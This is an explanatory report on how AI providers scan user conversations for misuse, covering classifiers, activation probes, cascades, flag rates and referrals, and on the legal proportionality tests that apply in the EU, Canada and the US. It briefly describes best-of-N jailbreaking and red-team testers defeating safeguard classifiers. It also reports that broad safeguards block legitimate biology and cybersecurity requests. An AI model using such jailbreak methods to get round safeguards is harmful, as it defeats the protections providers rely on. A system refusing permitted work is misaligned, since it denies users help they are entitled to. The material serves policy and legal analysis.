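# Proportionality tests for AI providers scanning user conversations for misuse

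## How AI providers scan conversations

Scanning means using software to check people's conversations with an AI model for signs of misuse, such as attempts to build a weapon, plan an attack or break into computers. The companies that run the models (the providers) do this, including Anthropic for Claude, OpenAI for ChatGPT and Google for Gemini. Only software checks most conversations. Staff read some of the rest, and the police receive a few.

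Scanning burdens privacy and free expression, and lawyers judge such burdens with a proportionality test made up of four questions. Does the measure serve a purpose that the law accepts as a reason for limiting a right (legitimate aim)? Does it help achieve that purpose (suitability)? Would something less intrusive work as well (necessity)? Does the benefit outweigh the burden on the people affected (balancing)?

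A proportionality test is useful only if the assessor knows what happens at each step of scanning and applies the test to each step separately. A program that scores a message and discards the score burdens the user far less than an employee who opens the conversation, and a police file is a greater burden still.

### The path of a message

In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, the company contacted the authorities, and officers arrested her on a charge of making written threats. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) use the case to illustrate five stages: conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. They argue that people share information under the norms of a particular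 setting, so each new recipient or purpose needs its own justification.

At the conversation stage, the text goes to the provider's servers, where the model processes it to produce a reply. The provider keeps a copy unless a setting or contract rules that out. Cheon and colleagues treat answering the user as the baseline purpose, the only one that needs no further defence. They acknowledge that this is a normative choice and that they did not derive it from what users expect.

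Detection adds a second purpose for processing the conversation. A program scans the same text for risk and creates a new record, called a flag, that marks the conversation as suspicious before any human has read it.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes human review by trained staff, who assess flagged accounts and conversations in context. That context includes the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, so one flag can lead them to read far more than the message that triggered it. The reviewers may dismiss the case, find a breach of policy, or escalate it. OpenAI was already using human review in 2025, when The Stack reported the company's statement that a small team reviews the conversations of users who plan to harm others.

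Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* covers conversations from business customers whose data the company previously did not store. It says that no staff can read these conversations by default. A flag can give a small set of approved reviewers controlled access, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. This log would let an assessor count how often people read the conversations.

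In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the public terms and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users of this in its interface.

After review, OpenAI may close the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Most cases end there. If conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police. This is a referral, meaning a report that the provider makes without a request from the authority. The police may receive all or part of the conversation and account information.

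Conversations can be kept and reused after they are scanned. Police who receive a conversation can pass it to prosecutors and courts, at which point, as Cheon and colleagues note, the purpose shifts from preventing harm to punishing someone. Christakis found that reviewed chats can remain with the provider for up to three years after the user deletes them, and safety scores for up to seven. Providers also use scanned conversations to improve the scanning. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sampled real conversations about software flaws that its monitoring had picked out, and had a language model grade them to measure how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. This is a sensible way to find errors, but an assessment should list it as a further use of the text.

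### From score to flag

A classifier is a program that scores how likely a text is to belong to a category, such as help with weapons. Anthropic builds its classifiers by giving Claude models written instructions or extra training, and runs several at once, each for specific types of harm. OpenAI lists classifiers alongside reasoning models, which work through a case in steps before giving a result; hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material; and blocklists of barred items.

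The provider picks a threshold, and the system flags every conversation whose score passes it. Where to set the threshold is a policy choice, because lowering it catches more misuse but also flags more harmless conversations. A hypothetical example illustrates this tradeoff.

Suppose users hold one million conversations in a day and 100 of them are real misuse. The base rate, the share of all conversations that are real misuse, is 0.01%. The classifier flags 1,080 conversations, of which 80 are real misuse and 1,000 are false positives, meaning harmless conversations that were flagged. Recall, the share of real misuse that the classifier flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real misuse, is 80 out of 1,080, or about 7%.

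The classifier in this example wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but harmless conversations are so much more common that reviewers would open twelve or thirteen of them for every real case. If the provider lowers the threshold so that the classifier catches 95 of the 100 real cases, and false positives rise to 5,000, precision drops to about 2%.

Recall is the hardest of these figures to establish because misuse that a classifier misses is never flagged. Providers therefore measure it on examples they have already labelled. Anthropic's overall recall figure for Fable 5.1's safeguards against cyberattacks is the share of harmful examples in such a test that the classifiers flagged, and recall among real users could differ.

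Companies also publish flag rates. A flag rate is the share of all traffic that a system flags, rightly or wrongly, and readers easily mistake it for an error rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, for a system that Anthropic designed to prevent help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If misuse is rarer than that, some of the flags must be false, but the rate alone doesn't show how many.

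### Reading the question, the answer or both

Anthropic's earlier design used two classifiers. One scored the user's prompt before the model answered, and the other scored the answer as the model produced it, without the prompt. But an answer can look harmless on its own and be dangerous in the context of the user's question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt, then scores the growing answer in small batches, each time together with the preceding conversation. The system can stop an answer partway through.

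The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, but paid testers trying to defeat the system found serious failures about half as often per query. In a proportionality assessment, the added context is a benefit because it should reduce mistakes about what a user meant. The drawback is that the system processes whole exchanges to judge any part of them, so a provider cannot describe the measure as a check on isolated phrases.

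### Probes inside the model

Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive. A probe avoids most of the expense. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers at each of its layers, which researchers call activations. A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on those numbers in place of the words. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

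where x is the list of activations at one point in the text, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes the result into a range from 0 to 1. The output p is the estimated probability that the text is harmful.

This gives a score for each token (a word or part of a word), and the system has to combine the scores. An average over a very long conversation can hide one dangerous paragraph, while with a simple maximum, one odd token can get the whole conversation flagged. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over a sliding window during training, so that the probe gives a high score only to a consistent run of suspicious tokens. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes they trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones. One of their remedies computes weighted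 averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested probes on prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, an earlier Google model. Harmful requests in this area are hard to identify because they closely resemble the everyday work of people who defend computer systems. The best probes performed about as well as classifiers built on full language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google has since added probes of this kind to the public version of Gemini. The researchers acknowledge that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

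The low cost of probes matters legally as well as commercially. When scanning was expensive, providers had a business reason to scan selectively. A probe uses numbers that the model computes anyway, so scanning every conversation costs almost nothing, and any limit on its scope has to come from a judgement about users' rights. Scanning can still affect those rights when no person or second model reads the conversation, because the probe produces an assessment of what the user wrote that the provider can store or act on.

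### Cascades

Providers run classifiers in a cascade. A classifier that needs little compute scores all traffic and passes only the suspicious part to a stronger one that needs more. Engineers can set the first classifier's threshold low and accept many false positives, because a hit leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

In one version that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic to it. The final version uses a probe as the first classifier and combines a probe with a separate language model as the second. When they ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic, whereas the previous generation had refused 0.38%. It used about a fortieth of the computing power that the exchange classifier needs alone.

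Google's researchers tested a different rule, with two thresholds on the probe's score:

- At or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- At or above the upper threshold, it flags the prompt at once.
- In between, a language model examines the prompt and its result stands.

Kramár and colleagues found that sending about 8% of cases to the language model produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Under this rule, a prompt with a very high probe score gets no second check from the language model, whereas in Anthropic's cascade the stronger classifier examines everything the first filter flags.

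In a cascade, the share of conversations a provider flags also depends on which step is counted. In Anthropic's work, it could be a tenth of traffic or one exchange in 2,000 (the two figures come from different versions of the system, but the gap is typical of the design). A provider that reports only the final figure leaves out most of the conversations its programs selected for a closer look.

### What a flag sets off

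Some flags change how a request is answered within seconds. According to Anthropic, a probe in Fable 5.1 screens all traffic and escalates anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a trained language-model classifier. The probe and classifier results together determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers blocked requests instead.

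Anthropic introduced this arrangement with an earlier model in June 2026. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the system switched to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, and users were told each time. Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards broad, so they caught most requests about biology and chemistry, including plainly legitimate ones. A flag in such a system mostly shows that a topic is sensitive and is poor evidence that the user means harm. A provider that counted flags against users' accounts would put legitimate users, such as biology students, under suspicion.

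In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, thezvi reported that Anthropic had planned to weaken answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user. The company dropped the plan within 48 hours after heavy criticism. Disclosure matters to users because they cannot contest an intervention they do not know about.

Pressure for broad safeguards is growing as models become more capable. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public version of the current generation keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, for which it requires safeguards that robustly prevent malicious use.

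Real-time blocking can work without a human reader or any lasting record, so it intrudes on privacy about as little as any response to a flag can. It harms free enquiry instead, when a researcher or student gets a worse answer.

### Analysis across many requests

Other misuse shows up only over time. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Each looks like a stray attempt, and the pattern appears only when a program compares them. Espionage and extortion campaigns are hard to detect for the same reason, because the people behind them can spread the work over many ordinary-looking requests. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic also argues that it can hardly detect someone using a stolen password on a business customer's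 account without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

OpenAI similarly says of violence that a single message may seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but analysis over days or weeks judges a user rather than a single message, as a real-time classifier does. It also requires the provider, or someone else, to store harmless conversations along with harmful ones, because no one knows beforehand which will form a pattern. By default, Anthropic stores conversations with its most capable models for at least 30 days.

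### Consumer chat, business accounts and zero retention

How much of this scanning applies depends on how a person accesses the model. Consumers use the provider's own app under standard terms. Businesses sign contracts, often with tighter rules on data. Developers connect their own software to the model through a programming interface, either directly with the provider or through a cloud company such as Amazon, and the people using that software may have no account with the provider. Some organisations have negotiated zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts or answers once it has responded.

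A provider that does not retain conversations may still scan them. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models under special data rules, customers with a temporary zero-retention arrangement are exempt from the storage and review of stored data, but real-time classifiers still apply to all traffic. The table shows the rules for the Fable models in November 2026.

| Route to the model | Real-time classifiers | Later analysis of stored text | Who holds the stored text |
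|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | Yes | Yes | Anthropic |
| Business accounts and programming interfaces, standard terms | Yes | Yes | Anthropic or, on some cloud services, the cloud company |
| Temporary zero-retention arrangement | Yes | No | Nobody |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Yes | Yes | The customer, in its own cloud storage |

The practice in the last row is recent. In June 2026 Anthropic required 30-day storage for all business traffic on its strongest models, and business customers objected. By September it had announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, developed with more than 100 customers, which keeps the monitoring but moves the stored data to the customer's side. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported the start of a public beta on 24 November. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, by contrast, monitors for safety without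 retaining customers' prompts and outputs, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

These arrangements bear directly on necessity because they are evidence that a provider can look for patterns of misuse without holding the conversations itself. Neither is available to ordinary consumers. In the customer-held version, the customer investigates the alerts internally (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). When the customer is an employer, the person who opens a flagged conversation may be a colleague from the security department, and some employees would like that less than having a stranger at Anthropic open it.

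### What the providers leave out

The three companies disclose different things. Anthropic has published the most engineering detail, including classifier designs and flag rates. In its safety notice, OpenAI explains more fully what reviewers look at and what they can do to a user's account. Google's researchers have described their probes in detail, but the company says little about its other safeguards. In its 2026 responsibility report, Google mentions that automated systems and human reviews monitor for misuse after launch. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats safeguards against misuse as part of its broader risk management.

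The gaps in disclosure are widest where the consequences for users are most serious. Cheon and colleagues had three evaluators read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. None of the companies disclosed which specific facts lead to a referral, what the exceptions are, or whether they tell the user afterwards. Several documents also conflicted, with a broad right to share data in one place and a narrow safety notice in another, and no company stated which prevailed. The study covers only published policies, so the companies may have clear internal rules, but users cannot know whether they do.

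Christakis found a similar gap around outside contractors. Users typically cannot tell which vendors may see their conversations, or under what safeguards. He, too, relied on public documents and screens and did not audit what the companies do in practice.

People inside a provider should be able to find most of the missing facts: the threshold in force for each classifier, the number of flags at each step of the cascade, the number of conversations that staff opened, and what they concluded. An outside assessor has to ask for them. Without these facts, an assessor may be able to describe a scanning system in some detail but cannot tell how many innocent people's conversations its reviewers read.

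## Choosing the legal test that applies

Courts developed the proportionality test to limit what governments may do to people. But companies do most of the scanning of AI conversations, and whether and how the test applies to them depends on the jurisdiction. EU and Canadian privacy statutes apply a version of the four questions to private firms, while the United States has no general law that does so. An assessor who picks the wrong version may accept an aim that the law rejects or place the burden of proof on the wrong party.

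### Where the four questions come from

The proportionality test comes from Germany. Prussian courts used an early form of it in the nineteenth century to restrain the police, and the Federal Constitutional Court has applied it since the 1950s to laws that limit basic rights. The court asks whether a measure has a legitimate purpose (*legitimer Zweck*) and whether it is suitable (*geeignet*), necessary (*erforderlich*) and appropriate (*angemessen*). The last of these questions is the balancing step.

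Canada's Supreme Court set out a close equivalent in *R v Oakes* (1986). According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies (2019), the government must first show an objective "of sufficient importance to warrant overriding a constitutionally protected right". The means must then have a rational connection to the objective and impair the right as little as possible. Finally, the effects must be proportionate to the objective. According to Simon Fraser University's summary of the case, a more harmful measure needs a more important objective.

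In *Oakes*, police had caught the defendant with a small amount of hashish oil, and the statute presumed that he meant to sell it unless he proved otherwise. The court struck down the presumption because having a small quantity of a drug does not make someone a likely dealer. A classifier that infers intent from a few words is open to the same objection.

The European texts are less explicit about the steps, and judges have filled in the rest. Under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must be "provided for by law" and respect the essence of the right. "Subject to the principle of proportionality", it must also be necessary and genuinely serve an objective of general interest or protect the rights of others. Article 8(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a public authority interfere with privacy only "in accordance with the law" and when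 "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed aim, such as public safety or the prevention of crime.

Both European texts also require the interference to have a basis in law that people can read and whose effects they can foresee, a condition the four questions leave out. A company cannot make law, so the nearest thing it can offer is a published rule specific enough for users to predict what gets flagged and who will then read it. None of the companies that Cheon and colleagues studied had published which facts lead to a referral.

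### Who decided on the scanning, and where

If a statute requires the scanning, the full four-step test applies to the statute, and the state has to defend it. The company then only has to assess whether its scanning goes beyond what the statute requires. If the company scans by choice, it has to justify the whole measure under privacy law.

State encouragement is common and falls between these cases. After an attack, a minister may press providers to watch for threats even though no law requires it. In the EU, this pressure gives the company no legal basis for scanning, because a "legal obligation" has to rest on EU or national law. In the United States, enough encouragement can make a company's search count as a government search.

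Location also affects which test applies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies established in the EU and foreign companies that offer services to people there. One national regulator leads on cross-border cases, usually the one where the company has its main EU office. For OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, that points to Ireland. Even under the GDPR, the answer may depend on which regulator handles the case. In *Legitimate interest in practice* (2026), the Irish legal scholar TJ McIntyre was surprised to find that national approaches diverge enough to create, in effect, choice-of-law problems.

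| Situation | Test | Who must justify or prove |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own choice, users in the EU | GDPR legitimate interests | The company |
| Company's own choice, users in Canada | Appropriate purposes | In practice, the company |
| Company's own choice, users in the United States | No general test | Whoever challenges the scanning |
| Company acting for the government, United States | Fourth Amendment | The defendant must show that the company acted for the government, which must then justify the search |
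| Statute requires scanning, EU or Canada | Four-step test, applied to the statute | The state |

### Legitimate interests under the GDPR

A company that processes personal data in the EU needs one of the six legal bases in the GDPR. Consent is a poor fit for scanning because the people the provider most wants to catch would refuse. The usual candidate is Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest of the company or a third party, unless the interests or rights of the people affected override that interest.

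The EU's highest court, the CJEU, sets three conditions for relying on legitimate interests, all of which must be met: interest, necessity and balancing. It also puts the burden of proof on the company. The test has no separate step for suitability, so an assessor should examine it under necessity, because scanning that does not work cannot be necessary. *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), a consultation draft from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, requires the company to carry out and document the assessment before scanning starts, and to examine each purpose separately. A provider therefore cannot justify blocking, account bans, classifier training and police reports with one paragraph about safety.

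The **interest** must be lawful, real and precisely stated. *One-stop-shop Case Digest* (McIntyre, 2026), which reviews 62 cross-border decisions by national regulators and five by the board, finds that vagueness is among the most common reasons for failure. Meta, for example, defended publishing the contact details of children with Instagram business accounts by citing its interest in "innovative products and features" that help young people express themselves. The board found this too vague to assess. "Keeping our services safe" would probably be too vague as well, but "preventing the model from giving users working instructions for nerve agents" is specific enough to test.

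Regulators have accepted several interests similar to an AI provider's, including stopping banned users from returning and, in principle, protecting an online marketplace by blocking abusive users. In the marketplace case, the company had reduced the visibility of users' posts without telling them. The Lithuanian regulator found that this failed on necessity and balancing, even though the aim was sound. An AI provider that secretly gave flagged users worse answers would be in a similar position.

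The most awkward ruling for providers is the Bavarian regulator's decision on Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises to verify identity. The regulator held that a private operator could not claim general public interests, such as the privacy of internet users. It also refused to count the benefit to Worldcoin's users as a third party's interest, because the GDPR defines a third party as someone other than the person whose data the company processes. McIntyre quotes the regulator's worry that companies would otherwise become custodians of people's interests and make decisions "over their head". On this reasoning, a provider that scans for signs of suicide cannot simply cite the user's benefit. It has to name an interest of its own, such as not supplying a product that deepens a crisis, or find another legal basis.

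**Necessity.** Scanning is necessary, in the CJEU's words, only if the interest it serves "cannot reasonably be achieved just as effectively by other means less restrictive" of people's rights. The provider must also collect no more data than it needs. Both requirements apply at every stage of scanning, so a provider might show that it needs to score each message but fail to show that it needs to store harmless ones for a month.

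**Balancing.** This step takes into account what users reasonably expect, the scale of the processing, its effect on people, and whether they are children. The EDPB draft warns that security tools can involve intrusive analysis of the content of communications, which counts against the company. Most users probably expect a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but far fewer would expect an employee to read what they wrote about their marriage. Of the five providers that Christakis compared, only one warned of human review in its interface.

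A provider that meets all three conditions may still not be allowed to scan conversations. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data about health, religion, political opinions or sex life, unless a listed exception applies, and legitimate interest is not on the list. The CJEU has held that when a company collects sensitive and other data together in bulk and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. Because people tell chatbots about all of these subjects, a provider relying on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) also needs an Article 9 exception, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

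### Can a company claim crime-fighting as its own interest?

In 2019 Germany's competition authority ordered changes to the way Facebook combined its users' data with records of what they did on other websites and apps. Meta, Facebook's owner, challenged the order, and a German court asked the CJEU which of the company's stated purposes could justify the practice. One of these purposes was sharing information with law-enforcement agencies to prevent, detect and prosecute crimes.

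The judgment in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023) rejected that purpose. A private operator such as Meta cannot in principle treat it as a legitimate interest, because it is "unrelated to its economic and commercial activity". The court closed most of the other routes too:

- Legal obligation works only if a law actually requires the processing.
- Public task is unlikely to fit, since nobody had entrusted Meta with one.
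- Vital interests, meaning the protection of someone's life, cannot justify monitoring in "a purely abstract and preventive manner".

The last point allows for emergencies. If staff are looking at a flagged conversation in which someone describes an attack planned for tonight, they have a specific life to protect, but scanning the other million conversations that day needs a different justification.

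The judgment leaves room for a provider to argue that it may scan conversations to protect its own service. Under the judgment, network security is a legitimate interest of Meta, but the German court had to check whether the data was really needed for it. An AI provider can also argue, as a social network usually cannot, that its own product would write the malware or explain the synthesis. Preventing that is part of controlling what the company sells, and failure could lose it customers and lead to lawsuits. The argument is stronger still for stolen accounts, ban evasion and attempts to break the model's safeguards.

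The argument gets weaker as the model contributes less. When a user only announces an attack, as the woman in Florida did, the product has added little or nothing to the danger, and a system built to find such statements comes close to the policing that the court ruled out. A provider could reply that its reputation suffers when an attacker has confided in its chatbot. But if reputation were enough, any company could claim a commercial interest in fighting crime by citing bad publicity, and the ruling would restrict very little.

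Referrals raise the same problem. The recitals of the GDPR, which explain its purpose, treat reporting possible crimes "in individual cases" as a legitimate interest. The EDPB draft reconciles this with the judgment by accepting that a company may be able to rely on legitimate interests when it occasionally comes across a possible crime and wants to report it, but not when it collects data systematically so that it can supply the police.

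The same classifier could put a provider in either group, depending on why the provider built it and what it does with the results. The provider should record both. If most flags for violence lead to refusals or account bans and only a few lead to police referrals, the provider can plausibly say that it enforces its own rules and sometimes finds something worse. That explanation is hard to believe if police referrals are almost the only result.

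Regulators have applied the ruling in other settings. Flightradar, a website that tracks aircraft, pointed out that police used its data in investigations. The Swedish regulator appears to have disregarded this, citing the ruling, and accepted the site on other grounds, including its value to the aviation industry and the media. In a response to the board's consultation, AIG called the line between preventing fraud and preventing crime artificial. The objection has some merit, since a provider that shuts down a phishing operation protects itself and prevents a crime by the same act. Under the ruling, however, that provider can still rely on the part of its purpose that concerns its own service.

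### How the EDPS applied the ruling to message scanning

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who advises the EU's institutions, has considered how the ruling affects voluntary scanning in connection with a temporary EU law that let messaging services look for child sexual abuse material. That law has since expired and been brought back. It lifted a confidentiality rule but did not supply a legal basis under the GDPR, and companies had relied on at least three different ones: vital interests, public task and legitimate interests.

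The EDPS's *Opinion 7/2026 on the Proposal for a Regulation extending the application* (2026) found difficulties with nearly all the legal bases for voluntary scanning for child sexual abuse. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* was an obstacle to relying on vital interests or legitimate interests, and legal obligation was unavailable because the scanning was voluntary. The EDPS considered public task the most suitable basis, but only if legislators wrote such a task into the law, which it recommended. If companies need a statute before they can scan for child sexual abuse, an AI provider has a weaker case for scanning for crime in general without one.

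In its opinion, the EDPS also objected on proportionality grounds to the very broad discretion that companies had over whether and how to scan, and recommended confining detection to a subset of communications that met set criteria. It suggested using less intrusive data first, such as traffic data, and examining content only where that data raised the likelihood of finding something. The cascades that AI providers use resemble this approach, but even the probe that uses the least compute processes the content of every conversation.

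The EDPS took its strongest position on detecting grooming, which requires software to infer from text whether an adult is soliciting a child. It considered general, automated analysis of all text messages for this purpose disproportionate, even when the software looked only for key indicators. A classifier for violent intent makes the same kind of probabilistic inference from ordinary language.

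The opinion is advice to legislators and does not bind any company. It concerns companies that scanned private messages between people for child sexual abuse, not companies trying to stop misuse of a product that answers its users. An AI provider that scans for requests for weapons help can cite these differences as reasons to give the opinion less weight, but they apply less to a provider that scans for confessions and threats.

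### Message confidentiality and the ban on general monitoring

The EU's ePrivacy Directive prohibits intercepting or surveilling communications without the consent of the users concerned, unless a law allows it. Where the directive applies, providers cannot rely on legitimate interests instead. Whether it covers chatbots depends on what counts as a communications service. For messaging apps and similar services, EU telecoms law defines this as a service for exchanging information between a finite number of persons. Someone writing to a chatbot is not exchanging information with another person. The better reading is therefore that the directive's rule on messages does not cover an ordinary conversation with an AI model, even if the conversation feels private.

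Some products are harder to classify. A model may be part of a group chat or built into a messaging app, and an assistant with access to a user's inbox reads emails from people who never agreed to the scanning. In these cases the scanned text includes messages between humans, so an assessor should consider whether the confidentiality rule applies.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, forbids the state to impose a general obligation on providers to monitor the information they store or to look for illegal activity. The ban does not limit scanning that providers choose to do, though they sometimes cite it as if it did. A separate article protects voluntary investigations by ensuring that a service does not lose its liability shield merely because it carried them out.

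It is also uncertain whether a chatbot is an intermediary. In *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks*, written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Kaun (2026) argues that chatbots fit the definition of a hosting service because they store prompts at users' request. But a chatbot also writes its own answers, which hosting does not usually involve. If Kaun is right, providers would gain the protection against general monitoring duties, and would have to tell the authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life.

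### Canada's appropriate-purposes test

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses lets a company collect, use or disclose personal information only for purposes "that a reasonable person would consider are appropriate in the circumstances". Consent does not remove this limit. To apply it, the Privacy Commissioner has long used four questions:

1. Is the measure demonstrably necessary to meet a specific need?
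2. Is it likely to be effective in meeting that need?
3. Is the loss of privacy proportional to the benefit?
4. Is there a less privacy-invasive way to achieve the same end?

This is the *Oakes* test adapted for organisations, with the last two steps in reverse order. Two features make it easier to use for AI scanning than the GDPR version. It assesses effectiveness separately, so a provider cannot pass without evidence that its classifiers catch misuse. Its wording also does not prevent a company from treating crime prevention as its purpose, if a reasonable person would find that purpose appropriate.

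A Federal Court judge applied the four questions to security cameras in a rail yard in *Eastmond v Canadian Pacific Railway* (2004). The judge sided with the company, partly because it kept the recordings locked away and looked at them only after an incident. A provider's stored conversations are comparable to those recordings, but its misuse detection is different because it scores every user's conversations, whereas the cameras only recorded the people who walked past.

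### The United States and the private search

The US Constitution restrains the government, so the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches does not apply to a company that examines conversations on its own servers for its own reasons. No federal statute requires private firms in general to answer the four proportionality questions.

Some narrower US rules resemble a proportionality test. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a business's use of personal data to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to its purposes. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and the practice's benefits do not outweigh that injury. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that some US privacy laws tie the use of chatbot data to what users reasonably expect, given the nature of the service and its privacy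 notices. An American provider can therefore face questions about balancing, but only under particular statutes and usually after someone has complained.

The Fourth Amendment applies when a company acts as the government's agent. The leading case on online services is *United States v Rosenow*, which a federal appeals court for the western states decided in 2022. Yahoo had investigated and reported accounts connected with the sale of live-streamed child sexual abuse, and Facebook had also searched Carsten Rosenow's accounts. Rosenow argued that both companies had been working for the government. Federal law requires providers to report such material, and Yahoo's investigators had been in contact with federal agents.

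The court asked whether the government knew of and acquiesced in the searches, and whether the companies meant to assist the police or to further their own ends. It ruled against Rosenow. The statute requires companies to report what they find but not to search, and both companies had business reasons for keeping abusers off their services, regardless of their contact with the police.

Government encouragement can sometimes be enough to make a private search count as a government search. In *Skinner v Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that drug tests of railway workers were government searches even though the federal rules in question allowed railways to test without requiring it. The rules had removed legal obstacles to testing and made plain that the government wanted the results. A law that shielded AI providers from liability for scanning and gave the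 police access to their flags would be rather similar.

If a company's search is private, the police may repeat it without a warrant but may not go beyond it. In *United States v Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee opening the files. The same appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open them. Some other appeals courts disagree about such matches, which are very reliable. The argument for a warrant is stronger when a classifier flags a conversation that nobody at the provider has read, because the flag is only an estimate. In the United States, human review before a referral can therefore affect whether the police need a warrant, as well as catch errors.

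In both the EU and the United States, it is safer for a provider to scan for its own reasons, and to have written them down beforehand, than to scan in order to help the police. A provider that scans to help the police has trouble finding a legal basis in the EU. In the United States, the same motive could turn its scanning into a government search and endanger the prosecution.

### Laws that require detection

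Most of the new American duties concern suicide and self-harm. New York requires operators of AI companions (systems that simulate an ongoing human relationship) to have protocols that detect and address suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. California requires operators to publish and follow prevention protocols and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service. Baker McKenzie notes that California's definition of a companion chatbot is broader than New York's because it depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs. A general-purpose provider should check whether California's definition covers its system.

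Duties like these involve a great deal of scanning. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, calculate from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT has more than a million suicide-related conversations a week, too many for any operator to find by hand. A New York operator can cite the statute to justify looking for signs of suicide, but not to justify keeping the results for other purposes or searching the same text for crimes. Because the state compels the detection, passing the results to the police would raise the *Skinner* problem, while offering a helpline number does not.

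More such laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, with harm detection as one of its categories. Australia already has an enforceable online safety code that covers companion chatbots.

The EU's AI Act is the closest thing to a law requiring detection of dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs as an example of a suitable safeguard. Signing the code is voluntary, and a signatory may choose other safeguards. A provider that cites the Act as its legal obligation to scan would therefore have to show that it could not have met its duty without scanning. California's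 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that promises monitoring in its framework must carry it out.

None of these laws requires a provider to search every conversation for planned violence, so a company that does so has to defend the search as its own choice.

### Does a test made for states fit companies?

Some companies apply a proportionality test, or say they do, where no law requires it. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should avoid infringing people's rights, look for harm they may be causing, and remedy it. The principles are not legally binding, but they give a company a reason to examine its own conduct by human-rights standards.

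Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users post, is the most developed example of applying the test for state limits on free expression to a company. The board asks whether Meta's rule was clear, whether it had a legitimate aim, and whether the action was necessary and proportionate. It publishes its reasons, and its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, though its policy recommendations do not. An AI provider could copy the written reasons and the outside reviewers. Appeals would be harder to copy, because users who don't know that a reviewer has read their conversation can't complain about it, as they could about a removed post.

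A serious objection to applying a proportionality test to companies is that they differ from states. A state answers to voters and courts, acts through public laws, and has no private interests to weigh against a citizen's rights. A company has a business to run, and EU law recognises its freedom to run it. Users can also leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a state. And if the company applies the test to itself, it chooses the aim, supplies the evidence and decides whether the test is met. Evelyn Douek makes a related criticism in *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021), arguing that human-rights law leaves the hardest questions about online speech open while giving companies legitimacy they have not earned.

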